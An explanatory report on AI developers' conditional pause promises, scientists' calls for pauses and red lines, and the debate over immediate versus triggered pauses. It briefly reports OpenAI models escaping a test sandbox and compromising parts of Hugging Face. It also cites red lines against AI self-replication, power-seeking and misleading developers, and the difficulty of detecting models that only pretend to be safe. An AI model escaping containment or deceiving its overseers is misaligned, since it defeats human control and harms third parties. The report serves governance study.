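# Promises to pause AI development: what scientists asked for and what developers adopted

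## What makes a promise to stop conditional?

An AI developer here means a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Since 2023, several developers have published promises to stop training or releasing a model if it becomes too dangerous for the protections they have. Scientists have also asked companies and governments to promise to stop, generally on stricter terms. Most of the scientists' proposals have conditions too, so the word "conditional", which people often apply to the companies' promises, isn't enough to distinguish them. The word has three separate meanings, and a promise can be conditional in one sense without the others.

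### Training, scaling up and release

A model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. A developer trains the model by adjusting the weights, first on huge quantities of text and then, usually, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. Scaling up means pushing abilities beyond those of earlier models. The best-known method is a bigger training run on more computers. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR also counted better tools, better prompting and extra rounds of training. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Release, or deployment, means letting outsiders use the model. It usually follows a period of internal use, when the company's own staff use the model to write code or run experiments.

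Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that spending on training the leading models was tripling every year. By early 2026 the big companies had announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Stopping for even a few months is therefore expensive, apart from any ground the developer loses to rivals.

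The obvious reason to hold back a release is that users might do harm with the model. METR considered a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its developer would need confidence that no user inside or outside the company could get that help. It would also need enough security to stop anyone from stealing the weights, because a thief could run the model without the developer's restrictions. If the developer couldn't prevent misuse, it would have to withhold the model from everyone, including its own staff. If it couldn't secure the weights, it would have to protect them as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security improved.

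Training and testing also carry risks, which looked fairly theoretical in 2023 but look much less so now. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A promise about release alone could not have prevented this, because it happened during testing. The following month, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. It now considered large reinforcement learning runs among its riskiest work, because they can combine a very capable model with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

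### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Most frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments, which Bengio and colleagues describe as specific safety measures a company will take if it finds specific dangerous capabilities in its systems. The "if" is usually a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Safeguards include filtering out dangerous requests, protecting the weights from theft, and monitoring what the model does. The halt clause is the part of the framework that covers when the developer will stop.

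The UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that sixteen companies had agreed to publish frameworks of this kind. At least twelve companies had one by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

### Three ways to be conditional

Most promises to stop have the form "If T happens, we will stop activity S, unless E." They are conditional on the trigger T and the exception E. They also depend on the company keeping the promise as written, because the company can rewrite it.

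A triggered halt begins only when a stated condition is met, whereas an immediate pause begins at once, whatever tests show. In 2023, for example, Anthropic promised in *Responsible Capability Scaling* to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its progress outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. A firm promise to stop at a clear and early warning sign may bind a company more tightly than a vague promise to stop now. The two are still different requests, and METR revised its 2023 guide after readers worried that it had presented conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause that worked globally and reliably.

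Exceptions can apply even after the trigger for a pause has been met. The most important one in this field is the competitor clause, which lets a developer change its requirements because of what rivals do. Anthropic's first policy had a narrow version for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on course to cause a global catastrophe, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They argue that this clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle from early on, although many readers took the promise to pause as binding.

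A company can also rewrite its policy. OpenAI called its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a "living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase for its own policy. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), declared that their approaches "may evolve", with public updates to explain why. Some of this is reasonable, since the science of testing models is young and a policy frozen in 2023 would now be badly out of date. But it also lets a company drop a promise whenever it wants. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version in under three years. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026 by amending the policy, so it did not need to invoke the competitor exception. It wrote in the new text that the situation it feared, in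 which it paused while careless rivals pressed ahead, had not yet arisen.

### Four questions to put to a promise

A conditional promise to stop should specify both the dangerous ability that triggers it and the standard of proof. In August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, its highest level, in an unreleased model called Astra. A company that acts when it cannot rule an ability out will stop earlier than one that waits for proof. The difference matters because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show its absence. A trigger can also depend on what others do instead of on the model. When Anthropic called for a global slowdown in 2026, its condition was that major developers and governments stop at the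 same time, under a system that outsiders could verify, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development*.

A promise to stop may cover training, internal use, release, or some part of these. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release and suitable security during development. The framework uses the words "halt further development" only for "Critical", where the halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would be adequate. A stop can also be partial. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller-scale training continued. Fortune, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), reported that the company had never before paused any of its development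 over safety. OpenAI called this "pacing", which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without ending it, so that safety work can keep up. More than 1,200 employees of the leading developers had used the same word in July, in a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

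A promise to stop may include exceptions, and it matters how narrow they are and what a developer must do to use them. METR suggested in 2023 that a developer might keep scaling if rivals' conduct made the risk unacceptably high and it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Few companies would want to make that announcement, and the requirement is meant to discourage them from using the exception.

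In nearly every case, the company that made the promise decides when it applies and whether to lift or amend it. At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff makes recommendations and the leadership accepts or rejects them, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports in its scorecard *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the leading frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits. If crossing a threshold would force a costly stop, a company that judges itself has a reason not to declare the threshold crossed. Williams and Freund list this incentive among Anthropic's grounds for rewriting its policy.

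### One dangerous model, four promises

Suppose Company A is partway through training a model. On 1 March its testers find that the model gives real help to people with basic scientific training who want to make a known biological weapon. The company's filters cannot block that help, and its engineers expect to build ones that can by 1 September. Company B, a rival, will probably have a model with the same ability by 1 June. Nobody knows yet what safeguards B will use.

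If Company A has promised an immediate pause, it must pause whatever the test result. If the pause had begun in January, A would not be training this model in March. If it begins on 1 March, A must stop every training run that the pause covers, including runs on models with no dangerous abilities. However, a promise about training does not by itself prohibit A from releasing what it has already trained. And if the pause has a fixed length, for example six months, it ends on 1 September even if the filters are not ready.

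Suppose A has promised a triggered halt without exceptions, covering training, internal use and release. On 1 March it must stop training this model, stop staff from using it and cancel any plans to launch it. A can keep working on models that lack the ability. The halt lasts until the safeguards are ready, which may be later than September, since engineers' estimates slip. On 1 June B catches up while A is still stopped, so B can pull ahead for at least three months. A narrower halt would restrict A much less. Under OpenAI's 2025 definitions, helping novices with known weapons is a High capability. On those terms A would have to withhold the model from the public but could keep training it, provided its security met the required standard.

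The effect of a competitor clause depends on whether it covers only what a rival has already done or also what it is about to do. OpenAI's clause applies only once the company has rigorously confirmed that a rival has developed or released such a system without comparable safeguards. On 1 March B has not done this, so A must stop, just as it would without the exception. If B launches in June with weak filters, A may lower its own requirements, provided it publicly admits doing so, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than B. If B's filters are good, A's requirements stay the same. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's second policy also covered a rival "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent measures. Under that wording, A's leaders could claim the exception on 1 March if they regarded three months as imminent and expected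 B to lack equivalent measures.

Finally, A may have said only that it "would consider" pausing. Its leaders then have to consider a pause on 1 March, but they could talk for an hour and resume training that afternoon, and no outsider could show that they had broken their word. They could also stop for a year. In its current policy, Anthropic similarly says it "would strongly consider pausing", although it also makes a few firmer commitments to delay in particular competitive situations.

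Three of these promises depend on A's own testers and managers to judge whether the help is "real". If A alone made the promises, it can amend all four. Under a voluntary framework, A's board could approve a new version on 2 March, publish it with a list of changes, and restart the training run.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking for an immediate six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
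- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy, with a promise to pause if its safeguards fall behind.
- 26 September 2023: METR publishes its guide to policies of this kind, including a suggested exception for competition.
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework.
- 20 May 2024: Bengio and colleagues ask governments, in the journal *Science*, to be ready to halt development in response to worrying capabilities.
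- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds, as the UK government announces.
- 15 October 2024: Anthropic's second policy takes effect, with the broader competitor exception that Williams and Freund describe.
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI issues version 2 of its framework, with its competitor clause.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic's version 3.0 takes effect and the commitment to pause disappears, as Williams and Freund record.
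- 2 April 2026: Anthropic adds that it may consider pausing even where its listed commitments do not apply.
- June 2026: Anthropic calls for a slowdown that all major developers would join, as Tech Newsday reports.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models compromised parts of Hugging Face during testing, as Axios reports.
- 28 July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of leading developers sign "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reports.
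- 7 August 2026: OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra.
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI discloses its two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models.

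## What did scientists ask companies and governments to do?

In the major public calls since 2023, scientists asked AI companies to stop together, or asked governments to be ready to stop them. None of the calls includes a plain request for one company to stop voluntarily while its rivals continue. The companies' promises are mostly about what each will do by itself, so they differ somewhat from what scientists requested.

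### A pause for every lab at once

The earliest call was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

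Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak. Two days later the institute reported over 1,500 professors and over 1,800 chief executives, and the count on the letter's page has since reached 31,810. The list is a poor measure of scientific opinion because many signatories weren't scientists and, in the first days, people maliciously added the names of others who had never agreed to sign.

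The letter sets no condition that would trigger a pause, because the signatories thought the time for one had already come. OpenAI had suggested that the most advanced projects might "at some point" need to agree to limit growth in the computing power they used. The signatories quoted this and wrote that the point was now.

The pause would apply only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Labs could keep selling existing products and making current systems safer and more accurate. But nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", which would make the pause hard for outsiders to verify. The institute later suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy. That is fairly easy to measure, but it would miss gains from better tools and prompting, which METR also counts as scaling up.

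The pause was not clearly limited to six months. During it, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that systems following them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". *Policymaking In The Pause*, a policy brief the Future of Life Institute published that April, described a pause lasting until the labs had such rules in place, which could take years. Yet when critics asked whether other countries would catch up, the institute replied that six months was too short for that. It also conceded that the wider coordination it wanted would take longer than six months. Its answer about rivals therefore applies only to the shortest version of its proposal.

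The letter has no exception for competition, but its requirement that every key lab take part has a similar effect. The institute believed that the labs wanted a pause themselves but felt pressure to keep going, and that a joint commitment would relieve that pressure. The signatories did not say what a willing lab should do if its rivals refused, and left that case to governments.

### Scientists who opposed the pause

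Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against the letter in an online discussion in April 2023 with Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team. Ng, who also opposed the letter, saw no realistic way to stop every team except government intervention, and thought that governments would set a terrible precedent by halting a technology they did not understand. He also argued that a pause would delay benefits in education and health care. LeCun was willing to regulate products that reach the public but saw no point in regulating research and development.

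Ng partly agrees with the signatories about enforcement, since they also relied on governments as a fallback. Their main disagreement is over whether governments would do more harm than good, and the letter does little to resolve it. LeCun's distinction between products and research is much less convincing now, because a rule about products would not have covered the testing that led to the Hugging Face breach of July 2026.

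Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors had a different complaint. The letter's first footnote cites their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, but they disagreed with how the institute used it. They thought that talk of powerful "digital minds" added to the hype around AI and drew attention away from harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers. They wanted rules on transparency and accountability. The institute responded to such criticism by saying that it cared about present harms too, and that nobody had to choose between the two concerns. This is reasonable as a statement of values, but legislators have limited time and a moratorium would take up a lot of it.

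Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the organisation from which METR grew, accepted much of the case for concern but doubted the value of pausing large training runs in the West while factories everywhere kept making AI chips. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that developers would have many more chips to train on when such a pause ended, so capabilities could jump quickly and make up for much of the delay. Some development would also move to countries with laxer rules during the pause. Christiano called the overall effect on catastrophic risk "more ambiguous" than that of a pause that also covered hardware, which he thought governments were unlikely to adopt without much clearer evidence of danger. But he also thought that governments that shared his view of the risk should already have policies that would often cause temporary pauses.

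### Wider agreement on a conditional pause

A survey from the same spring suggests that many experts held a similar view. Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked 92 experts whether they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. The 51 who replied worked at AI labs, universities and civil society groups. One statement was that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 statements, and 98% agreed with the most popular ones, which included outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities.

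I would put only moderate weight on this.

The researchers chose whom to invite, and 41 of the 92 people invited did not reply. The statement was also easy to agree with because it did not specify which capabilities are dangerous enough to require a pause or how long a pause should last. Jide Alaga and Schuett then proposed a more detailed version in *Coordinated Pausing*. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain research and development. Other developers would learn of the result and pause related work, and everyone would resume only after putting adequate precautions in place.

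### Governments that can halt development

In the best-known scientific paper on the subject, published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio and 24 co-authors made two main requests of the big AI companies. They asked them to devote at least a third of their research budgets to safety and ethical use, estimating that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. They also asked them to make if-then commitments promptly, in detail and under independent scrutiny, to fill the gap until regulation was complete. They did not ask any company to pledge a pause. A company could choose halting as its safety measure, but better filters or tighter security could also meet the request.

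"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" said governments must be prepared to halt the development and deployment of exceptionally capable future AI systems, such as autonomous ones that could escape human control, in response to "worrying capabilities". It said governments must also be prepared to license the development of these systems, restrict their autonomy in important social roles, and require access controls and security strong enough to keep out state-backed hackers. These measures would last "until adequate protections are ready".

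A government could meet the request to "be prepared to" halt AI development by passing the necessary laws and hiring staff, even if it never halted anything. The paper also calls for something stricter: policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches set milestones and relax if progress slows. It does not specify how much of a halt would be automatic and how much would depend on a minister's judgement.

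Their demand for safety cases may go further than the halt power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within acceptable limits. Aviation and medical-device companies already write them. An ordinary halt clause stops work only after someone finds evidence of danger, while a safety case requirement makes the developer produce evidence of safety before it takes a risky step. The difference matters when tests are inconclusive, which happens often because current tests can miss dangerous abilities. Suppose Company A's testers, from the earlier example, had come back in March with mixed results on biological weapons. Company A could continue under a halt clause that required a confirmed capability, but it would have to wait if a regulator required a safety case.

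Bengio and colleagues also saw the competitive problem that companies later cited when they loosened their promises. Without technical breakthroughs, they wrote, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind rivals who will take more risks. They proposed that regulators use the best company commitments to help set standards for all developers. The paper makes no exception for a company whose rivals behave badly, because binding rules would cover the rivals too. It contains no advice for such a company until those rules exist.

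The earlier version was milder. In October 2023, 24 of the 25 authors posted it as a preprint, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). It called for governments to be ready to "pause development in response to worrying capabilities". The *Science* text replaces "pause" with "halt", covers deployment as well as development, and adds limits on autonomy, the automatic triggers and the safety cases. The request to companies is almost identical in the two versions.

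The preprint's policy supplement called for regulators to have the power to audit and pause AI development, according to BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations*. BetaKit also reported that the signatories asked companies to adopt responsible scaling policies while they waited for regulation, and warned that such policies could not replace it. This is probably the closest the signatories came to asking companies for a pledge to pause. Anthropic had published the first policy under that name a month earlier, and it included a promise to pause, but the signatories endorsed the type of policy without writing that promise into their own text.

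A co-author of Bengio and colleagues' preprint, commenting online under it, called it the first joint expert statement on what governments and companies should do "aside from pausing AI", and was pleased that industry had taken no part. That is roughly right for the largest developers, though some co-authors had commercial ties. Pieter Abbeel, for example, was president of a robotics company, and the *Science* version also listed Jeff Clune as an adviser to Google DeepMind. Abbeel had signed neither the pause letter nor a one-sentence warning about extinction that May, and told TIME that he preferred the paper's cautious optimism. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the extinction warning, which contained no specific commitments. TIME judged that the paper's recommendations were not new and closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that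 May.

### Red lines agreed between Chinese and Western scientists

Several of the same people have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and the West. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed the first three statements, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Hinton signed the second and third. Prominent Chinese signatories are of particular interest because a common objection to pausing is that China would not join in.

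At the first meeting, in October 2023, the scientists recommended red lines that, if crossed, would require immediately shutting down the AI system, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. This would apply to a system that exists and may already be running, whereas the halt clauses in company frameworks mostly concern whether to continue training a system or to release it.

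In Beijing in March 2024, scientists drew up a list of red lines that AI systems should not cross. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, they proposed the lines as "an international coordination mechanism" and called the list non-exhaustive. One line rules out any system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, according to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024). Silicon UK reported the others: no system should unduly increase its power and influence, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or independently carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. A system also should not be able to mislead its creators about how likely it is to cross one of the other lines.

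Most of these lines concern what a system is able to do, so good enough tests could reveal a breach in a laboratory before anyone gets hurt. The line on power concerns behaviour, so a developer might discover a breach only after the system has acted. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are also open to interpretation. The Hugging Face incident, for instance, looks close to the line on cyberattacks, but whether it crossed that line depends on how one counts the damage.

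FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that the group met senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day in Beijing, and that the officials were enthusiastic about the statement. Their enthusiasm did not commit any government to enforcing the red lines.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice that September, proposed a "Safety Assurance Framework" that would require developers to show their national authorities that the systems they build or deploy will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. As with the safety cases in *Science*, the developer would bear the burden of proof. The statement also asked states to fund verification research so that countries could check one another's safety claims. Without it, the Chinese and American authorities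 would each have to trust the other to judge its own companies.

A fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. At the fifth, in London, the scientists warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Their priorities included protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening the safeguards on leading models and improving tests.

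### A prohibition on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published a second call on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In a single sentence, its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The institute defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed, along with five Nobel laureates, the retired US admiral Mike Mullen, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Prince Harry. More than 134,000 people have now signed.

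Signatories interpreted the statement differently. Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, a scientist writing in Asia Times, called the statement "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. Both readings fit the text. The prohibition is a ban because it would start at once, but it resembles the safety requirements on a new drug because it has conditions for ending. The requirement for public support goes beyond safety, because the prohibition would remain if the public did not want the technology, even if every scientist considered it safe.

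The statement is less clear about what a developer would have to stop doing. GPT-4 existed in 2023, so labs could at least compare their next model with it. Nobody had built a superintelligence in 2025, and the statement contains no measure of how close to one a training run may come. A company could sincerely support the prohibition and keep scaling up for years on the grounds that its next model would fall short of superintelligence. The statement also doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or judge whether scientists had reached a consensus.

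The institute published a poll at the same time, in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed from the second figure that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that does not follow, because people who don't support unregulated development may be undecided or may want both rules and a race. The 64% figure is better evidence for the statement, although the campaign itself released the poll.

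### Statements in 2026

The main scientific documents of 2026 contain fewer demands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and over 100 experts contributed to, summarises evidence for governments. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, sets out a research agenda that includes work on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Both would help someone decide when to stop AI development, but neither calls for stopping it.

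In 2025 scientists and public figures, including Bengio and Russell, urged governments to agree internationally on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement by an independent body. They suggested examples, such as a ban on AI systems that replicate themselves, but left the choice of lines to governments, according to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*. The most prominent call of 2026 to slow down came from inside the companies, in the July petition, whose signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

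### The calls under the four questions

| Call | What triggers the stop? | What stops? | Exception for competition | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter, March 2023 | Nothing; it starts at once | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | None; all key labs pause together | The labs jointly, or governments if the labs fail to act |
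| Bengio and colleagues, request to governments, May 2024 | "Worrying capabilities" in exceptionally capable systems | Development and deployment, until protections are adequate | None | Governments |
| Bengio and colleagues, request to companies, May 2024 | Red-line capabilities that each company specifies | Nothing in particular; each company names its own safety measures | None | Each company, under independent scrutiny, until regulation is complete |
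| IDAIS, first statement, October 2023 | A system crosses a red line | That system, by immediate shutdown | None | Governments |
| IDAIS, Venice statement, September 2024 | The developer cannot show that its system will stay within the red lines | Development or deployment of that system | None | National authorities |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nothing; it starts at once | Development of superintelligence, until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | None | Not specified |

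## Should a pause start now or wait for a warning sign?

The 2023 open letter asked labs to pause immediately, while most company promises take effect only when a dangerous ability appears. People who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about which to ask for. They published most of the arguments within five weeks in autumn 2023, and later events have tested several of them.

### The exchange of autumn 2023

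METR started this debate on 26 September with its guide to responsible scaling policies, which are safety frameworks that tie further scaling to test results. It wanted the idea to appeal both to people who sought a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests are accurate, development continues until dangerous abilities appear and then stops, so the two groups don't have to agree about the risk first.

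Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft its responsible scaling policy (RSP), argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask for that condition to go into companies' RSPs. Companies would make the promises first, and governments would then turn them into law. Hubinger thought that calls for a "pause" gave companies and governments nothing specific to adopt. That is a little unfair to the open letter, which named a threshold and a minimum length of six months, though few people defended six months as the right length.

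Some defenders of triggers would have preferred an immediate pause if they could have had one. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that if everyone shared his views there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on general improvements to AI, on the most useful new training algorithms and on making more of the chips used for large training runs. The pause would lift only when it was clear how to continue with negligible risk of catastrophe, and he thought the world might reasonably spend decades either paused or moving in small steps. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and so had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. Paul Christiano, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, likewise called an immediate pause the safest action in an ideal world. But he judged the current risk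 low enough that a company with a good plan for detecting danger could defensibly carry on, and guessed that very good policies might cut the risk tenfold.

Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards, thought the triggers were far too vague. Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, compared them unfavourably with practice in the nuclear industry. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, objected in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) that companies scale up by default unless something alarming turns up. Soares wanted them to promise not to scale up unless they really needed to, and to list the signs that would show the need. Soares thought the aim should be an indefinite pause, but still thought it good for companies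 to start naming conditions under which they would stop.

Hubinger replied to Campos that nobody in the argument thought the existing policies were sufficient. In Hubinger's view, they disagreed about whether adopting weak policies now would make strict laws easier or harder to pass later. Hubinger expected AI's growing economic importance to keep bringing the issue back into politics. Campos thought governments would copy the weak policies and then have too little time to correct them.

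### Agreement while the danger is hypothetical

The strongest argument for triggers is probably political. A company that expects no danger for decades loses little by promising to stop if danger appears. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that sceptics can expect the promise to mean little beyond running some tests, while people who expect danger soon can expect real protections soon. Hubinger added that companies and governments are much more willing to give up value they might have in the future than value they already have.

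In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to pause under certain conditions, but none of the leading developers ever agreed to an immediate pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks and found the commitments too vague to predict what a company would do or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every rival's best practices would have scored 54%, three times the median.

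Hubinger's reasoning also has a problem. If a promise is easy to make because its burden lies in the future, it gets harder to keep as that burden approaches. By early 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would have abilities that would probably cross the company's next thresholds. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy, described in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant abilities, because admitting them would have forced a damaging stop. This is the pressure one would expect as the time to keep a promise approaches, though Karnofsky did not think the company had actually made unreasonable calls.

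Hubinger's plan relied on governments to enforce pauses, because a company can't exempt itself from a law. In 2026, Karnofsky thought governments had not come close to requiring a pause under stated conditions. A reader who reviewed Hubinger's essay at the start of 2025 had already concluded that voluntary policies were not "pauses done right", although policies enforced by international regulation might be. Hubinger correctly answered that the original plan had included government enforcement from its second step, but this means the plan depended on a step that has not happened.

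### The price of waiting

One argument for waiting is that a pause triggered by a warning sign gives up almost nothing if dangerous abilities never appear, whereas an immediate pause gives up some benefits however large or small the risk is. The record since 2023 supports this argument somewhat. A lasting stop at GPT-4 would have deprived the world of more than three years of better models, and no model has yet caused what OpenAI calls severe harm. Continuing may still have been too risky, even though it has gone well so far.

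Waiting for a warning sign has a large advantage over pausing now only if the later pause is short. METR warned in 2023 that some AI abilities would need protections far beyond what was then achievable, and that a policy might have to commit to an indefinite pause until science had advanced enough to provide them. In 2026 Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic could not protect its model weights against state-backed thieves within two years except by pausing, potentially for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. So a company that waits may face a pause as long as the one it avoided, at a time when it has more revenue to lose.

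Waiting for a warning sign will probably also mean more competitors. Karnofsky expected any given ability to become cheaper to produce over time, which would bring in more developers. Soares asked what governments would do if the tests showed danger, the leading companies declared that they could not safely continue, and small research groups turned out to be close behind. A pause at that point would have to cover many more organisations. A commenter on *There is a solution to AI’s existential risk problem*, which proposes a treaty built on if-then commitments, asked whether the plan was simply to race to the brink and hope to be able to stop there.

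Waiting for a warning sign also carries some risk before the sign appears. Karnofsky pointed out in 2023 that thieves who steal a model's weights can keep improving the model with better tools and further training. A model that was harmless when its developer tested it could therefore become dangerous after it was stolen, and by then the developer could do nothing about it.

### Whether tests will show the danger in time

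Waiting for a warning sign assumes that someone will notice it. Capability tests measure whether a model could do something if it tried. In 2023 Hubinger was confident that developers could make these tests reliable with careful engineering and fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the task in question. But nobody yet knew how to test whether a model would choose to do harm. Hubinger proposed that policies leave an explicit gap for such tests, and that researchers fill it once they could examine a model's inner workings well enough to catch one that only pretended to be safe.

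Bengio and colleagues were less confident even about capability tests, describing the existing ones as spot checks in particular settings. A model that fails a test may succeed when the setting changes slightly or its developer gives it better tools. Users have often discovered a model's abilities only after its release. Decisions that depend on a model staying below a red line therefore need "large safety margins". Karnofsky conceded in 2024 that it would probably never be possible to fully rule out a dangerous ability.

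Karnofsky's account of how testers work helps to explain why. To test whether a model can walk a novice through building a biological weapon, the ideal experiment would recruit people with a college education but no relevant expertise, give them perhaps $50,000, six months and the model, and see whether a substantial share succeeded, compared with a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, since it would mean making and releasing weapons. Testers can run a laboratory study with a harmless substitute, but it is slow and expensive, so they mostly set quick tasks that are easier than the real one, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on an easy task almost certainly can't do the hard one, but testers learn much less when a model does well.

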